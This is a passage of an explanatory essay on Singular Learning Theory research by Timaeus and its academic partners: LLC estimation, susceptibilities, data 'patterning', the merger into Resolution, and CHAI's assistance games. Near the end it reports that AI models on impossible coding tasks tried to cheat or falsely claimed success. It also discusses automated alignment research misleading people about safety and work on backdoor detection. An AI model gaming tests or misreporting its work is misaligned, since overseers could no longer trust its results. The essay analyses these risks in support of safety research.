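Most of the engineering goes into computing the average. Older sampling methods need the gradient over the entire dataset at every step, which takes far too much computation for a large network. Lau and colleagues used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a method from 2011. Each SGLD step resembles an ordinary training step on a small random batch, with the pull towards the starting point and some random noise added, and takes about as much computation. On a small network, with datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples,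 SGLD's results agreed with those of a slower standard method.

The estimate can depend heavily on SGLD's step size. The loss w² is again simple enough to work out exactly. The table gives the average estimate from a chain of 500 steps that starts at the minimum, with n = 10,000, exact gradients and no localising term. The true value is 0.5.

| Step size | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 0.03 |
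| 0.00001 | 0.46 |
| 0.0001 | 0.52 |
| 0.001 | 1.09 |
| 0.002 | Grows without limit |

When the steps are too small, the chain has hardly left the minimum by the end of the run, and when they are too large, it overshoots. The fourth row is dangerous because the estimate is more than twice the true value, yet the run did not crash. One could spot the error here because λ cannot exceed 1/2 with one parameter, but the equivalent limit for a network with millions of parameters is far too high to help.

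To test the estimator at scale, Lau and colleagues needed large networks with known learning coefficients. Deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by one matrix after another, were the best candidates. A single matrix could do the same computation, but their losses are highly degenerate, and Miki Aoyagi, who belonged to neither group, had derived a formula for their learning coefficients. The team generated 545 random networks with about 1,000 to 100 million parameters, and the estimates followed the formula closely. For the largest networks, they had to use a step size 25 times smaller than for the smallest and run five times as many steps, of which they kept only the last tenth.

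Lau worked on the larger networks with Furman of Timaeus. All the reported experiments, including those on image classifiers and a language model, took about 470 GPU-hours. A university group could have run them on one A100 in less than three weeks.

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) pointed out in *From Global to Local* that Aoyagi's formula gives the *lowest* coefficient among all the best parameters of a deep linear network. Lau and colleagues had picked their parameters at random, so the formula gave only a lower bound on the true values. They had acknowledged the difference and expected it to be small, but an estimator that ran somewhat low could still have passed the check.

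Hitchcock, then still a doctoral student at Melbourne, and Hoogland built a better one. They used a result by the mathematicians Simon Pepin Lehalleur and Richárd Rimányi about the geometry of these networks, which let them generate parameters and calculate the exact LLC of each. Pepin Lehalleur explained the result to them and commented on an earlier version. This is probably the best instance of integration in the LLC's history, since recent algebraic geometry determined the values the software had to reproduce. A third party, Australia's national science agency CSIRO, supplied the GPUs.

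They compared five samplers. Each could produce accurate estimates at some step size, but many plain SGLD runs failed at the step sizes that gave the right average. Plain SGLD was accurate at typical parameters but gave values that were too low at the most degenerate ones. The best results came from a version of SGLD that uses a technique from RMSProp, a common training method. It keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradients and takes smaller steps where the gradients are large. This version worked over a wider range of step sizes, and its failures were easier to notice. When the step was too large, it gave absurd values or no number at all, whereas plain SGLD could return a plausible wrong answer. However, it tended to give values that were too high at typical parameters. The exact test at typical parameters covered only networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, because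 calculating the true value is too slow for larger ones.

Timaeus did the most to make the method available to others. By February 2024, it had released devinterp, a Python package that let newcomers estimate an LLC without writing a sampler. A year later, Timaeus reported that it had applied the technique to models with billions of parameters. It adapted step sizes as in RMSProp and found that a few hundred samples across a handful of chains often gave consistent results. Sampling needs more memory than training, so the team had to split models and data across many processors.

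Consistent results can still be wrong. Nobody knows the true LLC of a language model, and repeated runs with the same unsuitable step size will give similar estimates. Hitchcock and Hoogland mention published uses on language models of up to 100 million parameters, so the claim about billions rests mainly on Timaeus's own account. Tuning is also still tedious for other users. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), a study of networks that generalise long after they have memorised their training data, had to adjust its settings to keep SGLD numerically stable.

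### Pentagons and hexagons

Theory and experiment came closest together in the smallest network. Chen and colleagues studied the toy model of superposition, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues had introduced in 2022. In the main case, the network takes in six numbers, only one of which is non-zero at a time, compresses them to two and is trained to reconstruct all six. It has 18 parameters. Its weights can be drawn as six arrows in a plane, and in good solutions the arrows form regular polygons. A pentagon represents five of the inputs and leaves out the sixth, while a hexagon represents all six.

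The mathematicians derived the loss and the LLC of both shapes. The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and an LLC of 7, and the hexagon has a lower loss, 0.04819, and a higher LLC, 8.5. According to the free energy formula, the hexagon should take over when its advantage in loss outweighs its extra complexity:

0.02055 n = 1.5 log n + 2.75

The solution is n = 601. To test this, the team drew samples from the actual Bayesian distribution with a method slower but more reliable than SGLD. They used ten random datasets for each sample size and counted how often each shape appeared. The hexagon replaced the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples.

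This counts as a prediction because the inputs to the equation came from the geometry of the network, not from the samples, and the answer could easily have been 200 or 3,000. The precise figure is less significant, though, because the 2.75 is a rough allowance for the learner's initial bias toward small weights, and the team noted that such constant terms are poorly understood. Without it, the equation gives about 445. The calculation and the samples also appeared in the same paper, so outsiders can't tell which came first.

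The second half of the paper covers ordinary training by stochastic gradient descent, which matches the theory less closely. The team started many runs near a square arrangement with a high loss, so that transitions would be easier to see. In one batch of 30 random seeds, only about a quarter of the runs showed a transition. When the network did jump from one shape to another, the loss fell and the estimated LLC rose, as the theory suggests. But the jump from pentagon to hexagon, which the Bayesian calculation had predicted correctly, never occurred in training.

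Gradient descent may not follow the same transitions as a Bayesian learner, which can shift probability between distant regions, because it has to travel between them and may meet a barrier on the way. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed only a one-way link, the *Bayesian antecedent hypothesis*, which says that every transition in training has a corresponding Bayesian transition. The missing hexagon does not count against this, because the hypothesis allows Bayesian transitions that training never makes. They could not determine whether two of the transitions they saw in training had Bayesian counterparts.

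At very degenerate shapes, the estimator also returned negative values, which are impossible for an LLC. The team could correct these by changing the step size for each shape, but nobody can do that in advance for a training run whose path is unknown. They kept the settings fixed and relied on the order of the values, which was still right.

### Stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues then trained a transformer with about three million parameters on a recognisable task, predicting the next word or word fragment in text from the Pile, a large public collection. They estimated the LLC for copies of the network saved throughout training, smoothed the curve slightly and looked for plateaus, where it briefly stopped rising or falling. The plateaus divided training into five stages.

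The team looked for what had changed inside the model only after dividing its training into stages. In the first stage, the model learned which words tend to follow which. In the second, it began to use the positions of words and picked up common longer phrases. In the third, some of its components started to attend to the previous word, and in the fourth, others used this to continue a pattern that had occurred earlier in the text. Researchers call this mechanism an induction circuit and already knew that such models acquire it. Most of the stages matched a change of this kind, and training with other random seeds gave similar stages. A second transformer, trained on artificial regression problems, also went through stages. The team tried measures based on the curvature of the loss on this model, but they didn't show the boundaries between stages as clearly.

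The theory predicted only the general pattern of these results. The agenda of July 2023 had already proposed that structure forms in stages and that tools from SLT could find them, but this was a weak prediction, because almost any wavy curve has plateaus. Nobody could have derived from SLT that there would be five stages, or that word pairs would come before induction. The evidence for the stages is the agreement between their boundaries and measurements made in other ways. The team took its language architecture and some of its measurements from earlier work on induction, so it had less freedom to choose ones that favored its result. But it searched for the changes after it knew the boundaries, and with enough measurements a few are likely to match by chance.

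The test would have been stronger if the researchers had written down a fixed list of changes and dates before anyone computed the LLC curve. Murfet told AXRP that without the other results, telling this story from the small bumps in the loss curve would have felt like reading tea leaves.

Some of the results also fit the theory awkwardly. In the free energy formula, a transition to a lower loss normally requires a *higher* LLC, as in the move from pentagon to hexagon, but the LLC fell in some of the two transformers' stages. If the loss fell too, the new region has lower free energy than the old one at every sample size, so there is no trade-off to produce a transition. Hoogland and colleagues noted that smaller terms in the formula may play a part. That is possible, but a theory that allows the LLC to move either way rules out much less than the simple version did.

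### A solution that comes and goes

In early 2025, Liam Carroll and colleagues studied a stranger pattern in transformers trained on regression problems. Each input contained several examples of a hidden linear rule, drawn from a fixed pool of training tasks, and the model had to apply the rule to a new case. A transformer can use ridge regression to fit the rule afresh from the examples, which also works for rules outside the pool. Or it can memorise the pool and average over the rules that best fit the examples, which is more accurate on the training tasks but does not work for other rules.

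According to Timaeus, the models memorised when the pool was small and generalised when it was large. With pools of intermediate size, they first learned the general solution, ridge regression, and then switched to the memorised one. Carroll and colleagues called this *transient ridge*. They explained it by the same competition as before, in which ridge regression is favoured early because it is simpler, and memorisation is favoured later because it is more accurate, if it isn't too complex.

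As an invented example, suppose memorising lowers the loss by 0.01 and raises the LLC by 5. By the free energy formula, memorisation takes over once 0.01 n exceeds 5 log n, at about 4,200 examples. If a larger pool means memorising raises the LLC by 10 instead, the switch comes at about 9,100. A larger pool also makes the two solutions closer in accuracy, which delays the switch further. With a large enough pool, the switch would come after training ends, so the model keeps the general solution.

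Timaeus described the result as an explanation of transience that people had already observed. The explanation also implies something that can be checked separately, that the memorised solution should have a higher LLC when the pool is larger. The estimates could have shown otherwise, but they agreed. The study falls somewhere between the other two because it tested a definite claim about complexity but, unlike the toy-model study of the hexagon, did not calculate in advance when a given model would switch.

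### Theorems about a different learner

All three studies apply theorems about Bayesian learning to networks trained by gradient descent. A Bayesian learner weighs every possible parameter setting against the data, while gradient descent follows one path and may reuse the same examples many times. Murfet said on AXRP that expecting similar behaviour from the two "is not a theoretically justified step at this point in some rigorous sense", and he treated it as a guess that experiments could check.

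The toy model provides the best evidence about the guess, because there the team could observe both learners. The two shared the same polygons but not all the same transitions. Nobody can make this comparison in larger networks, where sampling the full Bayesian distribution is impossible. The LLC may be a good tool for studying training even if the free energy formula is a poor guide to when changes happen. The language model results support the usefulness of the LLC much more than they support the formula as a guide to timing.

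A smaller mismatch is that SLT defines the LLC only at a minimum, but people also apply the estimator during training, when the network isn't at one. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training by using a strong enough pull towards the current parameters, though the w⁴ example shows that a strong pull has a drawback.

The theory behind the sampling methods also has gaps. Most proofs that SGLD works assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance from the minimum. Hitchcock and Hoogland showed that this assumption fails for deep linear networks with two or more layers. The loss of such a network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so it already has degree four with two layers.

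With the loss w⁴, for example, the chain can diverge. If n = 10,000 and the step size is 0.001, the gradient step moves a parameter from w to w − 2.17w³. Near zero this is a small correction, but when w is more than about 0.96 from zero, the step overshoots to the other side and lands further away than it started. The next step is even larger, and the chain diverges. Samples usually stay within about 0.1 of the minimum, so a chain may run for a very long time without trouble, but no theorem can guarantee that it always will.

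Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore regard the success of local sampling as an open problem. Existing theorems don't explain why the samplers measure the right thing near the minimum in networks of up to 100 million parameters. Hitchcock and Hoogland argue that mathematicians should look for guarantees that hold near a minimum and work out which region a chain explores. Integration requires this kind of feedback from experimenters to theorists, though so far it has given the theorists a question more than it has changed the theory.

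*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) extended the principle of minimum description length, which prefers the model that allows the shortest encoding of the data, to degenerate models such as neural networks. It proved a new theorem showing that the length of a suitable code depends on the LLC. To study how far a model can be shrunk, it also compared the estimated LLC with practical ways of compressing networks.

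### Skalse's criticism

In 2023 the AI researcher Joar Skalse published a critique of SLT, and Timaeus directed its own readers to it. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions, which helps to explain why they do well on new data. Skalse disputed the claim that they do this because they prefer a low LLC, a larger claim than any of the three experiments made. As Lau and colleagues restate his objection, the claim is a tautology, because a low LLC means that a particular model has a lot of room near certain parameters, which is another way of describing the model's bias towards them. This leaves unexplained why the favoured functions should be simple in any ordinary sense.

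Lau and colleagues conceded the point and gave an example. A model with one parameter w, between 0 and 1, mixes two functions. A very simple function that returns its input unchanged has weight w⁸, and a huge table of random answers has the remaining weight. Near w = 1, where the model computes the simple function, the loss behaves like (1 − w)² and the coefficient is 1/2, while near w = 0, where it computes the random table, the loss behaves like w¹⁶ and the coefficient is 1/16.

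If the two functions differ by an average squared error of 1 and the tolerance is 0.0001, about 56% of all parameter values come close enough to the random table, but only about 0.13% come close enough to the simple function. By the LLC's standard, the random table is therefore simpler. The LLC measures complexity relative to a given model, so nonsense can count as simple if the model is badly designed.

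Lau and colleagues also offered a partial defence. Nobody builds networks like the one in the example, and the parameters of a real network seem to act more like a program's source code than like a dial between two ready-made answers. What is simple for a neural network may therefore usually be simple in a more general sense. They presented this as a direction for research, not as a finding.

Their experiments on an image classifier are consistent with this hope but don't test it. They varied the learning rate, batch size and momentum, with five random seeds for each setting. The changes that usually help a network generalise came with a lower LLC and better accuracy on new images. But the experiments compared networks of only one architecture and didn't independently measure how simple the learned functions were. The theorem about compression doesn't settle the matter either, since a code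 for a network's parameters presupposes the network.

Skalse's objection is much less serious when the LLC is used as a measuring instrument. Chen, Hoogland, Carroll and their colleagues compared values within a single architecture, for which simplicity relative to the model is enough. This is arguably also the right notion of simplicity for the safety question that Timaeus went on to study, whether safety training hides a bad behaviour instead of removing it. The answer depends on which change is easy for the network, even if that change would look complicated by another standard.

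## Why Timaeus brought theory in-house and merged into Resolution

Daniel Murfet has said little in public about why he gave up tenure in early 2025, and he mentioned only the new job in his MATS profile. His earlier doubts about the value of mathematics that a machine might soon do for a few cents suggest that he was thinking on a short timescale. His new colleagues were too. In its review of 2024, Timaeus expected 2025 to be pivotal, especially for theoretical approaches to alignment. Tenure protects work that may take decades, so it matters less to someone who expects the important decisions within a few years.

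The move changed Murfet's employer more than his role. He had set much of Timaeus's scientific direction since 2023, and could now do so full time. The host of The Cognitive Revolution podcast introduced him and Jesse Hoogland as Timaeus's founders in the episode *Embryology of AI*. The team didn't share an office. In early 2025, Timaeus was advertising remote jobs and expected to settle in Berkeley or London within six months.

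### What stayed at the universities

Murfet kept working with academics. In November and December 2025 he, Susan Wei and the mathematician Geordie Williamson ran the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, 'Mathematical Science of AI Safety'*, which lasted almost six weeks. They wanted to help mathematicians who want to contribute to AI safety but don't know where to start. Speakers included Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. The programme still listed Murfet under the University of Melbourne, perhaps because he kept an honorary post or nobody had updated the entry.

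Some of the theory still came from people the university had trained. Edmund Lau spoke about the theorem that links compression to the local learning coefficient (LLC), SLT's measure of a network's complexity. He had developed the theorem in his doctoral thesis, and Timaeus staff joined him on the paper. Hitchcock returned to the open problem he and Hoogland had described, which was why samplers measure the right thing near a minimum. The problem had come from experiments, and he presented new formulas for how long a sampler takes to leave a neighbourhood, though only for two special classes of loss function.

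Wei also remained a collaborator. In July 2026 she was the corresponding author of *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), which she wrote from Monash University with Murfet and Garrett Baker of Timaeus. Zach Furman moved in the other direction. He worked for Timaeus in 2024 and is listed under the University of Melbourne in *Zachary Furman*, his profile at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The partnership's lead theorist now worked inside Timaeus, while other academics contributed from outside.

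### Susceptibilities

The LLC gives one number for a whole network, and a refined version gives one for each part. In early 2025 Timaeus was developing a finer measure, the *susceptibility*, which describes how a part of the network would respond if the training data changed slightly. The term comes from physics, where it can refer to how much a material's magnetisation changes in a magnetic field.

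To estimate one, researchers take a trained transformer and freeze everything except one attention head, a component that draws information from earlier words. They let a sampler make small random changes to that head and record two numbers for each sample. One is φ, the rise in the average loss. The other is ℓ − L, the error on a particular word in its context minus the average loss. The susceptibility is

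χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two numbers tend to rise together. The LLC estimator averages a quantity like φ, so a positive susceptibility means that giving this word more weight in training would raise the head's estimated complexity. The sampler does not have to run again for each change in the data, because one set of samples gives the response to every word.

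Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Structural Inference*, using the small language model whose training Hoogland and colleagues had divided into stages. The model has 16 heads, so each word in context gets a list of 16 susceptibilities. In four models trained from different random seeds, these lists separated the heads of the induction circuit, which continues patterns from earlier in the text, from the other heads. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) then mapped the lists at successive points in training to show the structure forming.

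In *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), Gordon, Baker and colleagues moved to Pythia-14M, a public language model with 14 million parameters. They computed 780,000 such lists and found clusters for hundreds of patterns, from basic syntax to the conventions of particular fields. About half of the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders, a different technique, had found in a larger model of the same family. That agreement is useful because maps of this kind nearly always show some clusters, and readers can usually think of names for them.

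Timaeus had planned to finish the first paper on susceptibilities around April 2025, and it appeared that month. Timaeus kept to its schedule better than in 2024, but Murfet's change of employer can't explain much of the improvement, since the work was already under way when he moved. Timaeus had also planned to apply its tools to models with tens of billions of parameters during 2025. The published susceptibility papers concentrated on models with 3 million and 14 million parameters, although Gordon and colleagues report that the structure they found persists across model scales.

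### The Bayesian influence function

Developers often want to know which training examples made a model behave as it does. The classical tool is the influence function, which estimates how the model would change if one example counted for slightly more. Computing it requires dividing by the curvature of the loss or, with many parameters, inverting the Hessian, the matrix of all the curvatures. The loss w⁴ has zero curvature at its minimum, so the formula would divide by zero. Neural networks have many such flat directions, and the Hessian of a large model is also too big to compute.

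In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) replaced the inverse with a covariance over sampled networks near the trained one. This covariance exists even when the curvature is zero. They report that the method matches the best classical methods and runs on models with billions of parameters. It is most efficient for a few specific questions, because the classical approximations require a large computation before the first one.

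SLT helped explain why the old tool fails, and the sampler Timaeus had built for the LLC could supply the new one. Murfet was not an author, so the group could evidently develop ideas from SLT without him. According to Hoogland, someone outside Timaeus also built a successful backdoor detector that used the method as its measure, after Timaeus had dropped its own plan for one.

### Patterning

Interpretability researchers usually start with a trained network and ask what it has learned. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, asked the reverse, namely which training data would make a network learn something chosen in advance. If dh is a small change in the mix of training data and dμ is the change it causes in some measurement of the network, then

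dμ = χ dh

where χ is now a whole table of susceptibilities. Anyone who wants a particular dμ can invert the table to find the dh that produces it.

Suppose that adding 1% of example A raises the LLC of the first solution by 2 and doesn't affect the second, while adding 1% of example B raises the LLC of the second solution by 1 and doesn't affect the first. Removing 0.5% of A and adding 1% of B would then lower the first LLC by 1 and raise the second by 1. A real dataset has far more kinds of example than targets, so many changes would work, and the method picks the smallest.

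In the main experiment, small transformers learned to decide whether a string of brackets was correctly nested, a task taken from earlier work by Li and colleagues. The training data left out every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a wrong order, such as "))((". A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets of each type. Testing a network on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned, because only a network that counts accepts them.

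Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so only the LLC separates them in the free energy formula. If one rule's LLC is lower by 0.5, a Bayesian learner with 10,000 examples prefers it by about 100 to 1, other things being equal. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for examples that would raise the LLC of the rule they wanted to discourage.

Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained networks and identified two kinds of string that should affect the LLCs. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for an extra pair of closing brackets at the end, and more of them should raise the LLC of nesting. "Almost equal" strings have two brackets too many of one kind and tend to close brackets before opening them, and more of them should raise the LLC of counting. Wang and Murfet generated extra strings of each kind, checked the LLCs of 15 existing networks on the new data and trained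 100 new networks on each dataset.

| Training data | Expected effect on the LLC | Measured effect on the LLC | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | Higher for nesting | Higher for nesting, almost unchanged for counting | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | Higher for counting | Lower for both, especially nesting | 0.497 |

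With the "almost nested" strings, all 100 networks learned to count. This is surprising because near misses might be expected to teach a network to check nesting more carefully. The "almost equal" strings had a smaller effect. Chance alone would seldom produce a rise from 0.310 to 0.497 in 100 independent runs, but these runs came from ten random seeds with ten orderings of the data each, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than 100 independent runs would provide.

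The "almost equal" strings also worked for a different reason than expected. They were supposed to favour nesting by making counting more complex, but instead they did so by making nesting simpler. Wang and Murfet suggest that their formula holds exactly only for infinitesimal changes in the data, whereas they had made a sizeable one. That may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

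The paper's other main experiment used the three-million-parameter language model. Wang and Murfet selected the words most closely tied to the induction circuit and multiplied their weight in training by 0, 1, 2 or 4, training four networks at each setting. The circuit hardly formed when the weight was multiplied by 0. When it was multiplied by 4, the circuit formed earlier, and the networks often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two. This is a weaker test, since a network is unlikely to learn to continue repeated patterns if training doesn't reward it for doing so. Susceptibilities also took a lot of computation, so the team collected enough for only about 4,000 training steps and reused the data for up to 20,000.

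### Whether theory led, and whether one employer helped

Theory guided the bracket experiment more clearly than anything the group had done since its work on pentagons and hexagons. SLT supplied the quantity to change, susceptibilities identified the strings that should change it, and the retraining could have contradicted the prediction. But the experiment compared the new datasets only with the original one, so it doesn't show that using susceptibilities to choose examples works better than a simpler method. It also relied on the old assumption that gradient descent ends up where a Bayesian learner would. Wang and Murfet call this a hypothesis and count their results as evidence for it.

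The failed expectation about the "almost equal" strings has not yet led to a change in the theory. It is also unclear what the method will do for safety. Hoogland connected *Patterning*, accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, with biases in reward models, but the experiments in the January version involve only brackets and a very small language model. Wang and Murfet say the link between their measurements and safety needs further study.

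The theoretical starting point was a hypothesis in *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) that the geometry of the loss encodes the internal structure of the algorithm a model has learned. Will Troiani had been one of the Melbourne doctoral students. *Programs as Singularities* appeared in April 2025 and *Patterning* in January 2026, so it took at most nine months to test the idea. That is slower than the average project in the survey by Hao and colleagues, although *Structural Inference* had already tested part of the idea in April. Timaeus had expected theory to take at least two years to inform new alignment techniques, and an early demonstration took about one.

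Murfet published at least seven papers with other people from Timaeus in the 16 months from April 2025, up from about five in the 16 months after Timaeus launched. Timaeus also had more staff, more money and better coding tools in the later period, so the increase is weak evidence that sharing an employer helped. Wang and Murfet had already written a paper together in 2024, when a university still paid Murfet. The most plausible benefit of his move is that it gave him more time.

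### From Sequent to Resolution

In June 2026 Timaeus joined researchers from the Alignment Team of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) to launch a nonprofit, Sequent. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, who earlier worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, heads it. Murfet, Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi came from Timaeus, and Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts came from AISI.

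The Alignment Team had run the Alignment Project, a £30 million programme to support alignment research. According to the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute, Lau, by then at AISI, had a leading role in the programme's call for work on learning theory. Such a programme can fund theorists who stay with their current employers.

Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving AISI to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons, and that he would start a nonprofit there. When he left DeepMind, he thought most of the work he cared about was better suited to an AI company, because companies have the best models. He later called this "a bad take" and argued that companies pursue too narrow a range of safety strategies.

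Soon after the launch, the founders discovered that a friend and former colleague had recently started a software-verification company with the same name. They talked to the other company and, two weeks after the launch, renamed theirs Resolution. The name comes partly from the resolution of singularities, the technique for computing a learning coefficient exactly.

Resolution then announced a grant of up to $160 million from Coefficient Giving. The base of $108 million is more than 40 times what Timaeus had for 2025, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute the work needs. The two sides went from first conversation to confirmed grant in six weeks, a pace few academic funders could match. Resolution promises to pay staff well above nonprofit and academic norms and plans to buy a lot of compute, though not for large training runs.

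### The founders' argument

Resolution's founders think AI far beyond human ability could arrive within a few years. AI companies mostly test their models and fix what goes wrong, and the founders doubt that this can justify confidence in such a system before it exists. They think theory might, either by explaining how networks generalise or by proving that a training method becomes safe as training time and data grow. They expect such a proof to hold only under simplifying assumptions, not for real neural networks, and they want to bring practice as close to those assumptions as they can.

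No single approach seems likely to succeed, so they want to pursue several that could make up for each other's weaknesses. SLT may show when during training an intervention would change a model most, but not what the model ought to do. *Scalable oversight*, a family of methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily judge, might provide that. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue in front of a judge. Even if the best strategy in debate is honest, the method fails if ordinary training never reaches that strategy. Learning theory might show whether it does.

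The founders favour a large organisation partly because small nonprofits that work on theory have not yet changed how developers train the most capable models. They think most of these nonprofits cannot do the engineering this would require. Ideas also need to pass between the approaches quickly, and the founders worry about six-month gaps between separate groups.

Merging also makes some costs easier to share. Companies may refuse to give their newest models to outsiders who lack good security, which a small team can hardly afford. Automated research needs tools that several teams could use, and it uses a lot of paid model time. The founders expect one large organisation to raise this money more easily than many small ones.

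The people making these claims were recruiting staff and raising money, and Resolution is too new to have results that could test these claims. The security argument seems strongest to me, because the cost of security is mostly fixed and may decide whether a group can use the best models at all. I am less sure that small theory groups have had little influence because they are small. Their theories may not be ready, and $160 million would fix that only slowly.

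The argument about six-month gaps is weaker still. The founders' main example of fruitful exchange is the earlier work between Timaeus and the AISI team, which had different employers at the time. That work shows that the ideas complement each other, but also that researchers can discover this without merging. Resolution will have its main office in Berkeley and staff in London, Melbourne and elsewhere, so some staff will still face the distance and time differences that hinder other scientific teams. It also plans a federal structure in which each research director has substantial control over hiring and direction. That should preserve some of the independence of small teams but make frequent exchange less automatic.

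### Who trains the next researchers

Resolution aims to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, without training beginners. This harms beginners' prospects, and the founders concede that hiring experienced researchers may also worsen a shortage that already makes it hard to start new groups. They note that healthy sciences depend on contact between generations, and have asked for ideas about positions for younger researchers.

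This is a larger loss than it may appear, because Timaeus benefited so much from training that others had paid for. Carroll had been Murfet's master's student, and Lau, Hitchcock and Troiani were still doctoral students when the partnership began. George Wang went from research assistant to first author of *Patterning* in a little over two years. Resolution's current policy would probably have excluded most of them when they became useful to Timaeus.

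Some of this training can continue elsewhere. Wei is still at a university, and the founders are talking to other organisations that plan to develop new researchers. Resolution will also give away a small part of its grant, which could support students. But a six-week programme in Sydney can't replace a supervisor who meets a student every week for several years, and Melbourne has lost the person who did most of that supervision in SLT.

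### Coding agents as the engineering partner

Theorists originally paired with nonprofits because someone had to write and run the experiments. Coding agents now do part of that job. Resolution's founders also point to progress in mathematics, such as AI's recent disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. If agents can produce both code and proofs, a professor with a few students might not need a separate engineering partner.

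For small experiments this seems plausible. An agent could probably have written much of the code for the bracket study, and the networks were small enough for many university labs to train. Larger projects would still need compute, access to restricted models and people to maintain the tools. Resolution also expects a lot of mundane work on instructions for agents, automatic tests and ways for one company's model to check another's, which people must still do even if they no longer write the sampler.

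Judgement is harder to hand over to an agent. With a badly chosen step size, the LLC estimator can return twice the true value without any error message, so an agent's code might pass every ordinary test and still give the wrong result. Hitchcock and Hoogland could find such mistakes because algebraic geometry gave them exact values to compare against. This supports the founders' belief that theory makes automated research safer, because a false result would have to pass both a mathematical check and an experiment.

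*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that such checks will be enough. It argues that even if AI systems don't deliberately sabotage research, their work could convince people that a dangerous system is safe. Irving and Pfau are two of the paper's four authors, and Resolution cites it as a warning about its own plan.

Bowkis and colleagues call a task *crisp* if experts can agree on whether the answer is right, as they usually can with a proof or the code for an experiment. A task is *fuzzy* if it lacks clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check, like recognising a bus in a photograph, but people systematically misjudge others. The misjudged tasks include deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more capable one, and deciding which line of research deserves more money.

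Developers train AI systems partly on human approval, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be those people miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for, and they can produce more work than anyone has time to review. The paper cites developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. People can still catch many such failures, but they may miss them when the task has no clear answer.

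Combining the results is a separate problem, and it can arise even if no single paper contains a mistake. Suppose a model has an even chance of being dangerous before any evidence, and ten papers each halve the odds of danger. If the papers are independent, the probability of danger falls to about 0.1%. But if they all rely on an assumption that still has a 10% chance of being false, and are worthless if it is, the probability is about 5%.

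This weakens the founders' argument that theory and experiment provide two filters. The filters are less independent when the same AI system writes the proof and the code, or when both start from the same definition. Checking one company's model against another's reduces the risk from shared training, but both models could fail to detect a mistaken premise that people gave them. In the SLT work, for example, an agent could correctly prove a theorem about the LLC and correctly measure the LLC in a large model without anyone examining the assumption that the LLC matters for safety.

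The founders accept much of this. They say that models lack the research judgement of the best people, and they are not confident that automation will work in time. They plan to let experienced researchers direct much more work than they could otherwise supervise. This seems reasonable for work like the bracket experiment, where a wrong idea wastes some computer time and the next experiment can correct it. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about the final decision to deploy a very capable system, which may leave no chance to correct an error.

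Agents therefore reduce the need for a partner that mainly supplies programming, but they increase the need for people who understand both the theory and the experiment well enough to doubt a result. To study this, Bowkis and colleagues propose having teams of non-experts use agents to work on research problems that have already been solved. The teams would have different structures and review methods, and their answers would be checked against the known ones. If mathematicians replaced the non-experts, and some of them also had a research engineer, the same experiment would measure how much the engineer still adds.

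## Berkeley: engineers from BERI and FAR.AI for university research

From 2017 the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) hired people to help the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which the computer scientist Stuart Russell directs at the University of California, Berkeley. This was the first attempt in Berkeley to bring engineers to university theorists, and it was more modest than that of Timaeus, which wrote papers with its theorists from early on. Adam Gleave, one of CHAI's doctoral students, later founded FAR.AI, a nonprofit whose researchers and engineers write papers with professors, including Russell.

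CHAI had a theory that needed engineering. In the *CHAI 2020 Progress Report*, Russell (2020) objected to the usual practice of giving a machine a fixed objective. CHAI's alternative is the *assistance game*, in which a machine tries to do what a person wants without knowing exactly what that is, and uses the person's behaviour as evidence of it.

One result is that such a machine can gain by letting the person switch it off. Suppose it has a plan with a 60% chance of helping the person by 10 units and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm. Acting at once is worth 2 units on average. If the machine first gives the person a chance to stop it, and the person always judges the plan correctly, the average rises to 6. This safeguard fails if the machine wrongly becomes certain that the plan helps, because it then expects no gain from waiting.

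In 2020 Russell said CHAI was still in the first phase of making this theory practical. He thought most AI researchers would keep the old approach until someone showed that the new one could replace it in working systems.

### What BERI proposed to do

Andrew Critch founded BERI in 2017 and worked full-time at CHAI from that year until 2021. BERI therefore knew what the lab needed, but it was not an independent judge of how well its help worked.

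In its 2017 proposal, BERI described a pool of contractors who could move between research groups as needs arose. It had already lent CHAI a web developer. The student who used to maintain CHAI's website reported that the developer finished most requests the same day and needed almost no supervision. BERI also wanted to offer an event coordinator, an illustrator and somebody to typeset papers.

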